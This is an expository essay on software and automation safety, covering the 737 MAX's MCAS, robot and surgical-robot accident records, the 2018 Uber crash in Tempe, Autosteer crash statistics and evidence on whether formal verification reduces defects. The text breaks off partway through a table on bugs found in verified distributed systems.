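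Leveson writes that software-related accidents happen because people misunderstand what a program should do, and almost never because the program fails to satisfy its specification. In one of her examples, an F-16's computer raised the landing gear on command while the aircraft was on the runway, because nobody had required it to check whether the wheels were bearing weight. Another program released bombs and empty fuel tanks evenly to keep an aircraft balanced. It did this even when the aircraft was upside down, and a released object dented the wing and rolled off.

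If Leveson is right, making programs match their specifications more closely will prevent few accidents. But "almost never" is stronger than her evidence supports. The paper gives examples rather than a count, and it relies partly on Lutz's study of spacecraft software errors. Engineers found those errors before launch, and some were misreadings of correct requirements. The Therac-25 accidents, which Leveson investigated, involved programming errors, including a race condition and an overflowing counter.

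The 737 MAX crashes fit her argument better, though not perfectly. The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was faulty, so that crash was not purely an accident among working components. But the previous crew had survived the same fault. The fault was so dangerous because of how the sensor, MCAS, the alerts and the pilots affected each other.

### What verified software adds

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, accepts much of this argument but not the conclusion that verification matters little. In *What Use is Verified Software?* (2007), he notes that a system built from correct programs can fail, and that a satisfactory system can contain incorrect programs if other parts protect it from their faults.

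In many industries, a company must present a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A proof that the program meets its specification can still be good evidence in this argument, along with test results. Rushby gives an example in which an evaluator is 99% confident that the specification is right. A perfect proof can remove doubts about whether the program meets the specification, but the 1% doubt about the specification remains.

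Proof can also make test results easier to interpret. Littlewood and Wright, whose analysis Rushby discusses, found that passing harder tests can sometimes reduce an evaluator's confidence, because when severe tests find nothing, the standard for judging the results may be wrong and may be hiding failures. They showed that this effect disappears if a proof establishes that the program meets its entire specification, but many proofs cover only a small property, such as the absence of division by zero.

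Rushby is unsure how much such limited proofs are worth when they succeed, but he is more confident that they are useful when they fail, because a small violation can reveal a situation nobody had considered. Automated analysis has found errors in aircraft software that had passed the tests for the highest level of certification.

He also responds to Leveson's emphasis on interactions, arguing that engineers have the "luxury" of worrying about system accidents only because components have become reliable enough that they no longer cause most accidents. This is a fair reason not to neglect components, but it is not evidence that proof made them reliable. Hoare attributes most of that reliability to other methods.

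Rushby's more ambitious proposal is to apply formal methods to the requirements. People are good at describing how each part works but poor at predicting what happens when the parts are combined. Model checking can find these consequences, including ones that no designer has imagined. Engineers can also repeat the analysis whenever the design changes, which would have been useful when Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. Rushby concedes that different teams often build models that leave out each other's concerns. A model of MCAS without the cockpit alerts would have had the same gap as Boeing's simulator tests.

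### Models that include the pilot

Some formal models do include people. Researchers use them to look for mode confusion, where automation does something its pilots do not expect. The National Research Council cites a NASA formal methods programme that was studying the problem by 2001, well before the 737 MAX crashes. Such models can also represent pilots' tasks and checklists, but they quickly become too large to analyse completely, and simulation handles large systems better.

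*Models of Human-Automation Systems* (Barshi, Degani and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to the 737's stabiliser controls. It represents the controls as a state machine, a diagram of a system's possible states and the events that move it between them. It then compares the state machine's behaviour with what a pilot could know.

On the older 737 NG, pulling back on the control column stops the electric motor from pushing the nose down. A switch under the cockpit floor detects the pull and disconnects the motor. MCAS was supposed to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this switch whenever MCAS was pushing the nose down. Pulling back would still stop the stabiliser if the autopilot was moving it, but not if MCAS was.

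The cockpit did not show which system was responsible. Let x be the state in which the autopilot is moving the stabiliser and y the state in which MCAS is doing so. The danger is that

Display(x) = Display(y), but Result(x, pull) ≠ Result(y, pull)

The machine is completely predictable to its designers, but two of its states can look the same to a pilot and respond differently to the same action. Engineers can search any design for such pairs without foreseeing a faulty sensor or a crash, which is a strong answer to the question of who would have had to think of the right property.

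Barshi and colleagues also identified the unlimited accumulation of nose-down movement, but their description differs from the NTSB's. They write that MCAS activates again after five seconds if the reading is still high, whereas the NTSB describes this as happening after the pilots have used their switches. The movement would therefore accumulate even if the pilots did nothing in a model based on Barshi and colleagues' description, but only if they made corrections that were too small in one based on the NTSB's. Engineers would have to settle such differences before relying on a proof.

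These analyses also came after the accidents. Barshi and colleagues acknowledge this in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* but argue that designers could use the same method during development. They suggest that a clear display of the active mode, an alert or better training could have addressed the confusion. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing had already rejected an indicator light for MCAS, so it might not have fixed the problem even if it had identified it.

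Knowing about MCAS might not have been enough either. The Lion Air pilots had never heard of it, but the Ethiopian Airlines pilots had supposedly learned about it and reviewed the procedure for disabling it. Flight data suggest that they cut off the stabiliser's electric motor, but by then the stabiliser was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About half a minute before impact they apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in total would probably have helped them more than a better display.

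## Accidents with robots and early automated vehicles

Most of the computers described so far had a narrow task, such as moving a stabiliser or timing radar pulses. The accidents closest to those of autonomous systems involve industrial robots, surgical robots and early automated cars. Industrial robots mostly repeat programmed movements and surgical robots follow a surgeon's hands, but the cars had to identify what was around them and choose how to respond.

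### Workers killed or injured by robots

In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) counted 41 deaths. There is no settled definition of a robot, and the US census of fatal work injuries had no separate code for one. Layne therefore searched the census's short descriptions of each death for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read the results. Layne included any death involving a robot, even a worker's fall from a height while repairing one, so the total does not show how many robots malfunctioned.

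In 32 of the 41 cases the robot struck or crushed the worker while moving under its own power. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, and in 12 of these the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In one investigation Layne describes, a worker had climbed on top of a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine it served began its next cycle. In another, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again.

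The property that these robots violated is almost the same as the paper cutter's:

∀t ¬( Inside(t) ∧ Moving(t) )

or, in words, the robot never moves while someone is within its reach. Engineers could prove this for the program that controls a safety gate, if they assume that the gate's sensor works. But Layne recommends guards combined with shutting off the power completely and locking it off during such work. A padlock on the power switch protects the worker even if the program is wrong, though only if the worker uses it.

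Layne's employer, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, had earlier counted 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). That is 20 more than Layne found in a period two years longer, and Layne does not explain the difference. The earlier count may have included cases that Layne rejected, such as those in which the description mentioned a robot only as part of the worker's usual job. Layne still thought that 41 was probably too low, because the search would have missed descriptions that used words such as "manipulator" instead of "robot".

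Nineteen people died in the first half of the period and 22 in the second. Companies worldwide installed about 50,000 industrial robots in 1993 and 400,000 in 2017, so deaths per robot probably fell. Layne could not calculate a rate without knowing how many robots American companies used or how long people worked near them.

A Finnish study, reported in *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), found 25 severe robot accidents between 1989 and 2006, three of them fatal, in a country with about 6,000 robots. If Finland had used 6,000 robots throughout, there would have been one severe accident a year for every 4,300 robots. It presumably had fewer robots in the early years, which would make the true rate higher. Only about a fifth of the accidents happened while the robots were running automatically without disturbance.

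Injuries are much more common than deaths. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, only one of which was for a death. In 202 cases (19%) the robot had no power, so its program cannot have moved it by sending a wrong command. Overexertion and similar strains, for example while lifting parts, led to 222 claims. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards may have helped, but they did not compare the claims with the number of robots in use.

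Counts from other countries are hard to compare with these. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. It also gives 2007 as the year with the fewest accidents, which is outside that period.

The type of injury affects what a sensor has to detect. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, which analyses American reports of severe injuries, recommends collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities, and measures to reduce finger amputations. Proving that a robot stops whenever its sensor detects a person offers little protection if the sensor cannot detect a hand.

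### Surgical robots

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 surgical-robot reports that entered the FDA's public database between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a 2026 review, still calls these the most comprehensive data available. The main robot in use, the da Vinci, reproduces the surgeon's hand movements with small instruments inside the patient and doesn't choose its own actions. Fisher and colleagues excluded remote surgical robots from their case studies because these robots lack autonomy.

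This study includes a measure of how often the robots were used, which most of the accident record lacks. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures in the same period, so there were about eight reported deaths per 100,000 procedures. The combined rate of injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 from 2007 onwards.

These rates are lower limits. The reports imply a malfunction rate of 0.46% of procedures, but hospitals that published their own experience found an average of 3%.

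The rates also depend heavily on the operation. For heart, chest, head and neck surgery, Alemzadeh and colleagues estimated 52 deaths per 100,000 procedures, compared with six for gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Surgeons used the same kind of robot for both, but the operations in the first group are more complex, and surgeons had less experience doing them with a robot. A robot that hospitals use only for easy operations would therefore look safer than it is.

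Only five of the 144 deaths appear in reports that describe a technical problem. In the 86 death reports filed up to 2012, reporters attributed 43 deaths to the inherent risks of surgery, ten to the patient's history and six to mistakes by staff. The other 27 reports gave too little information. These attributions deserve some caution, because manufacturers and distributors filed 98% of all the reports.

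Formal verification could address only some of the malfunctions. In 1,557 reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, which no proof about a program would prevent. Another 1,078 reports, including 52 injuries and two deaths, concern instruments that operated in unintended ways. Some moved without a command from the surgeon, which violates a property that engineers can state:

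Move(t) → Command(t)

Others failed to move when they should have, so they satisfied this property and still disrupted the operation.

In the 536 reports of system errors, the surgical robot's own safety checks detected a fault and put it into a safe state. The surgical team had to switch to another technique in 330 of these cases. Although stopping a robot is usually harmless in a factory, it can leave a surgical patient in the middle of an operation, so proving that the robot always stops after a fault would not prove that the patient is safe.

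### How an automated car failed to avoid a pedestrian

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added an experimental driving system. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

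The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. It detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from its past positions and the goal assigned to objects of that class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane.

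Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using that object's past positions. If a woman crosses a road at 1.4 metres a second, for example, the system might record her at 0, 1.4 and 2.8 metres from the kerb at one-second intervals. From those positions it can predict that she will be 4.2 metres from the kerb one second later. If it reclassifies her at 2.8 metres and discards the earlier positions, it cannot calculate her speed and may predict that she will stay where she is.

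This happened repeatedly in Tempe:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
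| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Uber's automated driving system never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her speed only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, since it trained its operators to watch for them.

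The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. It then classified the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software was designed to suppress braking for one second while it checked for a false alarm or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

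After that second, the software was supposed to brake as hard as its limits allowed if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. It sounded the alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The limit on how fast braking could build up was also a problem. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was 22 metres from the woman when the system recognised the emergency. If it had started braking immediately but kept to its limits, it would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph, because the braking would not have had time to build up. Uber later raised the build-up limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. With that change and no delay, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph.

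### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided or softened the impact.

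Its statement of probable cause puts the operator's inattention first and lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Winfield and colleagues mention the *moral crumple zone*, in which a human operator takes the blame for an accident they did not fully control. The term fits this case only partly, because the operator broke an explicit rule against using a phone. But Uber had also given her a task that people do badly. Research on automation has consistently found that people are poor at watching for rare failures and become less attentive as failures become rarer.

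Uber also lacked other protections. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, and it had no safety department. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. In these simulations, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

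After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's braking on. It also brought back the second operator, removed the one-second delay and made its software keep the past positions of reclassified objects. In Uber's simulation, the updated software started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the crash. As with Volvo's result, the company was testing its own product.

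### Which of these failures a proof could have found

Engineers could have stated the requirement to keep an object's history in one line. Let H(o, t) be the set of past positions that the software uses for object o at time t:

Reclassified(o, t) → H(o, t) contains H(o, t − 1)

The original software violated this property, which does not require a definition of a pedestrian. It does depend on the software recognising the new detection as the same object, which is uncertain on a busy street.

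A tool could also have exposed the braking rule without anyone imagining this crash. Suppose that the one-second delay has passed, and compare two situations that differ only in the gap g between the car and an obstacle. A sensible rule never brakes less when the gap is smaller:

g₁ < g₂ → Braking(g₁) ≥ Braking(g₂)

Uber's rule fails this test. The car brakes as hard as its limits allow when the gap is just large enough for it to stop, but only slows down gradually when the gap is slightly smaller. The error was in the specification, so a proof that the code followed its specification would still have succeeded.

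Another option is a *runtime monitor*, a small separate program that checks the main one during operation and can override it. A monitor could ignore what an object is and consider only whether it is in the way. Let v be the car's speed, a the deceleration its brakes can achieve and r the time the brakes take to act. The monitor would enforce

InLane(o, t) ∧ Gap(o, t) ≤ v²/(2a) + v·r → FullBrake(t)

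or, in words, brake fully if an object is in the lane and the car has barely enough room to stop. When the lidar found something partly in the lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 28 metres away. It needed about 21 metres to stop at the 0.92 g that the police measured for this car and road. The monitor would have prevented the crash if the brakes had acted within about a third of a second. Volvo's simulated system, which typically braked 1.4 seconds before impact, gave a similar result.

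Such a monitor would be much easier to verify than the whole driving system, but it could also brake hard for harmless objects, such as a plastic bag. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried about false alarms. Sudden braking also risks a rear-end collision, and in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. Uber reported no increase in false emergency braking after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result may not hold at 45 mph.

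A proof could have established that an alarm sounds whenever a camera reports that the operator has looked away for more than a few seconds, which is how Uber's later monitoring system works, but it could not have made the operator pay attention. Management chose to use one operator instead of two, and analyzing the software would not have raised doubts about that choice unless the model included the people in the car.

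### Why learned perception is harder to verify

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing autonomous systems into three layers and certifying each separately. They also argue that regulators sometimes need to know why a system acted, as well as what it did. For example, a car may exceed the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored, or because speeding is the only way to avoid an accident.

In the Tempe crash, proving the decision rules correct would have affected only the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Engineers can prove that a car brakes whenever its software *represents* a person as being in its path. Uber's software did not represent the woman as being fully in the car's path until those last 1.2 seconds, so before then it could have followed such a rule without braking.

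To cover the earlier part, engineers would need to prove

Pedestrian(o) → Classified(o, pedestrian)

The left-hand side is a fact about the street, and the right-hand side is a value in the computer. Nobody has a formula that separates camera images and laser measurements of pedestrians from all others, so engineers use machine learning. They give a program many labelled examples, and it adjusts millions of internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels.

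What they can prove is a weaker property called *local robustness*. For a chosen image x, it says that every image x′ within a small distance ε gets the same classification:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε → f(x′) = f(x)

This property can rule out some erratic behaviour, such as a change of class after a tiny change in brightness, but it also holds if the program gives the same wrong answer for all of those images. It does not cover images farther from x, and a person who takes one step between two camera frames can change the image far more than ε allows.

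Learned programs aren't always this hard to specify. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) verified properties of small neural networks designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The networks' inputs were a few physical quantities, such as distance, speed and angle, so the researchers could state what a network should advise in a given region of the sky. The obstacle in a car is therefore less the learning itself than the use of raw sensor data as input. This suggests using proof for a car's controllers, decision rules and monitors, and testing for the perception system they all rely on.

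Machine learning already caused many of the problems in early road tests. California requires companies to report *disengagements*, in which the automated system fails or the test driver has to take control for safety. Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, analysed 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes from about 1.1 million miles of driving. They attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine learning system, including decisions that came too late. This category covers planning as well as perception, and the classification relied on the companies' own descriptions. Disengagements are also not accidents, and a cautious test driver who takes over early will produce more of them than one who is not watching the road, as in the Tempe crash.

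### Miles driven and the Autosteer dispute

At least three drivers died in the United States between 2016 and 2019 while using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it. The crashes were in Williston and Delray Beach, Florida, and Mountain View, California. The NTSB included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause of the Williston crash. It reached a similar finding about a non-fatal Tesla crash in Culver City, California. After the Williston crash, it recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to detect whether a driver is paying attention.

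The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated the Williston crash and reported in January 2017 that crash rates in Teslas had fallen by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. It compared airbag deployments per million miles before and after installation. In 2019 a consultancy, Quality Control Systems Corporation, obtained the data and published *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*. The firm found that complete mileage records existed for only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars, and that the crash rate in those cars had risen by 59%.

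Missing mileage can easily produce a false improvement. If 100 cars each drive 10,000 miles before Autosteer is installed and 10,000 after, with one crash among them in each period, the rate is one crash per million miles both times. If the records omit the miles before installation for half the cars but include the crash, the earlier rate appears to be two per million, and Autosteer appears to have halved it.

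The 59% increase is not a reliable estimate of Autosteer's effect either. Cars with complete records may have differed from the rest, and both calculations compared cars before and after installation without accounting for when drivers used the feature. The reanalysis undermines the claim that Autosteer made driving safer without establishing that it made driving more dangerous.

Even complete records would have said little about deaths. According to NTSB, 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, but Americans drive so much that this is only about one death per 90 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a fatality to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, this takes

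3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years.

Early testing covered far too few miles to show how automated cars compared with human drivers on safety. Uber's cars in Tempe, for example, had driven their 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. Even if all those miles had been automated and free of deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would have been about 540 per 100 million miles, roughly 500 times the rate for human drivers. The software also changed during testing, which weakens the evidence further. The small number of deaths in automated cars before 2019 is therefore almost no evidence of whether they were safer than human drivers.

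Later records are larger but have some of the same gaps. Since 2021 the US regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The reports omit the total distance the vehicles drove, and several reports can describe the same crash, so the numbers are not a sound basis for ranking companies by safety.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025), Kusano and colleagues estimated that cars Waymo operated without a driver had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. The researchers worked for Waymo, and serious crashes are rare enough that the estimate has a wide margin of error. It is still much better evidence than anything available in 2019. However, the study covers only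 one company's cars in a few cities. It also cannot establish a lower death rate by itself, because 56.7 million miles is only about a fifth of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated was needed. The study does not show how much formal verification contributed.

### Recording what a robot did

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash to within a fraction of a second because the car had recorded its classifications and plans. Winfield and colleagues want every robot to carry a comparable recorder, which they call an *ethical black box*. It would store sensor data, motor commands and the software's decisions. Their main concern is robots in homes, schools and hospitals, which are not fenced off and are used by untrained people. They expect accidents to be more common with these robots than with industrial ones, though they had little data to test this.

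They recommend investigating accidents with why-because analysis, a method that Peter Ladkin and colleagues developed. Investigators draw a graph of events and conditions and test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. They can also check the finished graph by formal proof, so formal methods can help to explain an accident even if they could not have prevented it.

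Winfield and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional woman, Rose, who falls at home and whose care robot fails to call for help. A cleaner's disinfectant has probably damaged the robot's sensors, Rose has forgotten her alarm bracelet, and the robot has lost its connection to the hub that links the devices in her home. The graph shows that the robot did not cause the fall and that repairing the sensors would not have been enough, because every alarm had to go through the hub. The first recommendation is therefore a backup connection. The example explains the method clearly, but an invented accident cannot show how well the method works on a real one. The researchers planned to test this by staging mock accidents with real robots and volunteer investigators.

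Winfield and colleagues also ask who would investigate a robot accident. The NTSB can examine a car crash, but no equivalent body existed for a robot in a private home, so the owner would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. They propose an independent lead investigator, working with outside experts on robots and on how people use them, a manager from the accident site and an engineer from the manufacturer. They also want regulators to record near misses, and favour keeping safety investigations separate from those that assign blame, as aviation does.

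The length of the recording matters too. Winfield and colleagues note that an aircraft's recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. In Tempe, a 30-second recording would have shown the changing classifications and the operator looking down, but not that she had been looking down for a third of the trip. The car's cameras could have alerted her supervisors to this.

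## Studies of whether formal methods reduce failures

Accident records can show that software needs to be safer, but not that formal methods would make it safer. To test that, researchers have to compare programs developed with formal methods to similar programs developed without them. The few who have done so counted defects (mistakes in the program) or the changes made to correct them, because accidents are too rare in any one project.

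### A London air traffic system

The best-known comparison concerns CDIS, a system that displays flight, weather and airport information to air traffic controllers in London. The British software company Praxis delivered it in 1992 and later opened its fault records to outside researchers. *Investigating the Influence of Formal Methods* (Pfleeger and Hatton, 1997) reports the results, and Finney (1998) gives the figures in a thesis on formal methods.

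Praxis had designed some modules, or parts of the program, in formal notations and the others informally. The researchers compared the two groups:

| Measure | Formal design | Informal design |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 102,326 | 78,278 |
| Changes per 1,000 lines to correct faults before delivery | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| Faults per module when testing each module separately | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Changes per 1,000 lines after delivery | 0.58 | 1.61 |

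The difference before delivery was small, but afterwards the informally designed code needed almost three times as many changes per line. The formally designed modules made up 57% of the code, so if the design method had made no difference, they would have accounted for about 105 of the 185 changes after delivery. They accounted for 59, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result could, however, be due to how Praxis divided the work. The company used formal design mainly for the critical modules and gave those to its best developers. It designed the user interface informally, and people notice faults in an interface quickly. The data cannot separate the effect of the notation from that of better programmers.

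The comparison may also understate the benefit of formal methods, because Praxis had already written much of the specification for the whole system in formal notations. This would have helped the people working on the informally designed modules too. Both kinds of code were unusually simple, which the researchers thought was probably a result of the formal specification.

CDIS also provides little evidence about proof, because Praxis carried out few proofs. Those it attempted on the network software revealed a fault in how processes interacted that testing would not have caught. Finney concludes that high reliability required a combination of formal specification, inspection and good testing, and that there was no quantitative evidence that formal design alone produces better code.

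### Teams that built the same program

Sobel and Clarkson (2002) had 20 teams of undergraduates write a program to schedule elevators. Some teams first specified the program in logic, and the others used no formal analysis. Sobel and Clarkson compared the programs for correctness, length and complexity, and found that the formal teams' programs were far more correct.

In *Comments on Formal Methods Application*, Berry and Tichy (2003) objected to the experiment's design because the students in the formal group had volunteered to learn formal methods. Better students may have been more likely to volunteer, and they might have written better programs even without the course. Assigning students to the groups at random would have addressed this problem.

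British Aerospace ran a small trial in which two teams developed the same device, a gateway that reads messages and sends each one to the output for its security classification. Both teams followed the company's usual process and neither used proof, but one also wrote a formal specification. Finney reports that the engineer who analysed the requirements formally raised about 60 questions on them, while the other team's engineer raised 40. Each asked about 24 questions on what the device should do. Most of the difference came from questions about data, of which the first engineer asked about 19 and the second asked four.

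The engineer using formal specification asked questions that revealed an exceptional case missing from the original requirements. The other team missed it until its program failed the formal team's tests. Fixing the program that late raised a standard measure of its complexity from 10 to 74. Formal specification had exposed the omission at no extra cost apart from training. But only one engineer on each team analysed the requirements, so the difference could also be because one of them was more careful.

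### What proof found on a naval system

Praxis used far more proof on SHOLIS, a system that warns crews on British naval ships when conditions are outside the limits for helicopter operations. King, Hammond and colleagues report in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (2000) that the engineers wrote the specification in Z, a notation based on set theory, and carried out roughly 150 proofs about it.

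For the program itself, a tool generated about 9,000 logical statements that had to be true. About 3,100 concerned what the program should do, and 5,900 concerned errors such as division by zero. Software proved 6,800 of the 9,000 automatically, and engineers dealt with nearly all the others with an interactive proof tool. Producing the proofs took 7% of the project's 19 person-years, or about 16 months of one person's time.

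About three quarters of the faults found by proofs about the specification came from checking when each operation could be carried out:

| Mistake in the specification | Faults |
|---|---|
| Contradictory rules | 11 |
| Missing cases | 7 |
| Wrong behaviour specified | 6 |
| Missing information about the order of events | 4 |
| Results left unspecified | 4 |

Most of these mistakes are of the same kinds as those in the fire-fighting water supply example, but they occurred in a real project. During the same period, and with similar effort, another team wrote test cases from the same specification. That team found four faults, while the engineers doing the proofs found 50.

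Proofs about the specification found more faults per day of work than any kind of testing. This comparison somewhat overstates their efficiency, because they were done first, when there were more faults to find. The proofs about the code came after much of the testing but still found faults more efficiently than tests of individual modules. One code proof revealed a path through the program that broke a safety rule. A developer then put the system into an invalid state by pressing a few buttons on the test installation.

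Testing also found faults that the proofs could not. Two were in small but critical calculations, where the proofs could not find them because the proof tool could not reason precisely about rounding errors. The faults found by testing the whole system were often in the requirements or in how the Z specification expressed them. King and colleagues had not analysed how serious the faults were, and they stress that SHOLIS was a commercial project, not a scientific experiment.

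### Defects after delivery

*Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) gives defect rates for delivered software. SHOLIS had 0.22 defects per thousand lines, and Mondex, a smart card project that Praxis completed in 1999, had 0.04. Good practice at the time achieved less than one defect per thousand lines. That benchmark came from a discussion among Ladkin and three other specialists, one of them from Praxis, rather than from a survey.

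The rates sound more precise than they are. Ladkin gives SHOLIS 27,000 lines and Mondex 100,000, so the numbers of defects were

0.22 × 27 ≈ 6 for SHOLIS

0.04 × 100 = 4 for Mondex

Even allowing for chance, both rates are well below one per thousand lines. The apparent fivefold improvement from SHOLIS to Mondex is much less certain. Ladkin says the line counts include comments and annotations, but the 27,000 lines for SHOLIS exclude them. King and colleagues counted 133,000 lines with them included, which would reduce the SHOLIS rate to about 0.05.

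These rates do not show that proof was responsible. Les Hatton achieved 0.24 failures per thousand executable lines, close to the rate for SHOLIS, with strict procedures for programming in C. Customers who pay for formal methods may also pay for better engineers and more testing. The counts include only defects that somebody finds, so a program with few users will tend to look better than an equally faulty one with many.

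### Reports from industry

IBM made some of the most influential claims for formal methods. It produced 37,000 lines of code from specifications in Z for the 1990 version of CICS, a program that banks and airlines use to process transactions. IBM reported that customers found 2.5 times fewer problems in this code over the first eight months. It also estimated that Z cut the release's development cost by 9%. In 1992 IBM and Oxford University's computing laboratory received a Queen's Award for the work.

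Finney found that the published evidence did not support such firm conclusions. The only graph had no scale on its vertical axis, and the reports did not make clear which other code IBM had used for comparison. It may have included 500,000 old lines that had attracted problem reports for years. IBM did not publish its calculation of the saving either, but Finney inferred that it was probably

37 × (y − x) × c

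where x is the number of problems per thousand lines of code written from Z, y is the number for the other code, and c is a standard cost of fixing one problem. This formula leaves out the cost of training staff and writing 2,000 pages of specifications.

The saving is also suspiciously large. The 37,000 lines made up about 14% of the new and changed code. If every line would have cost the same without Z, a 9% saving on the whole release means Z cut the cost of those lines by almost two thirds.

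Philips reported a similar success with a tool that checks tables describing how a system should behave and then generates code from them. According to *Software is infrastructure*, the generated code in one part of an X-ray machine had a quarter as many defects per line as handwritten code, and productivity, measured in lines of code, tripled. But if the tool needs three lines where a programmer would write one, productivity would appear to triple and the defect rate would fall to a third, even with the same mistakes in the program.

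Railways use formal methods more routinely. In the B method, engineers start with an abstract specification, add detail in steps and prove that each step preserves what came before. More than 100 metro lines run a signalling system developed this way. This is good evidence that companies can afford formal development and that it works on large systems. To learn whether it prevents accidents, researchers would need to compare these lines with similar ones whose signalling was developed differently.

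Reports of this kind are also a biased sample, since a company has little reason to publish about formal methods it tried and abandoned. In *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024), ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues set out to present successful applications, and state that they selected papers and testimonies using their own expertise and experience. Such a collection can show that formal methods sometimes work, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

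The individual errors that formal methods have found are more convincing evidence than average savings. At Amazon, a formal model revealed an error that took a sequence of 35 steps to trigger and that testing and code review had missed. *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* describes a bug in a standard Java sorting routine that extensive testing had missed. The smallest input that triggers it is a list of more than 67 million items. Researchers discovered in an afternoon that a condition the routine relied on did not always hold. Proof clearly finds errors that testing misses, though few users would ever have sorted such a list.

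Formal methods can also help with human-computer interaction, which caused most of the deaths in MacKenzie's count. Gleirscher and colleagues describe a project in which researchers translated the FDA's safety requirements for an infusion pump's controls into logic and used a proof tool to verify a design. Researchers who do this work agree that it can greatly reduce defects before a device reaches patients, but they base this on the designs they analysed, not on a fall in injuries.

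### Errors that remain after verification

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three distributed systems that other researchers had already formally verified. A distributed system runs on several computers that communicate over a network. Their paper, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), reports 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

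| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
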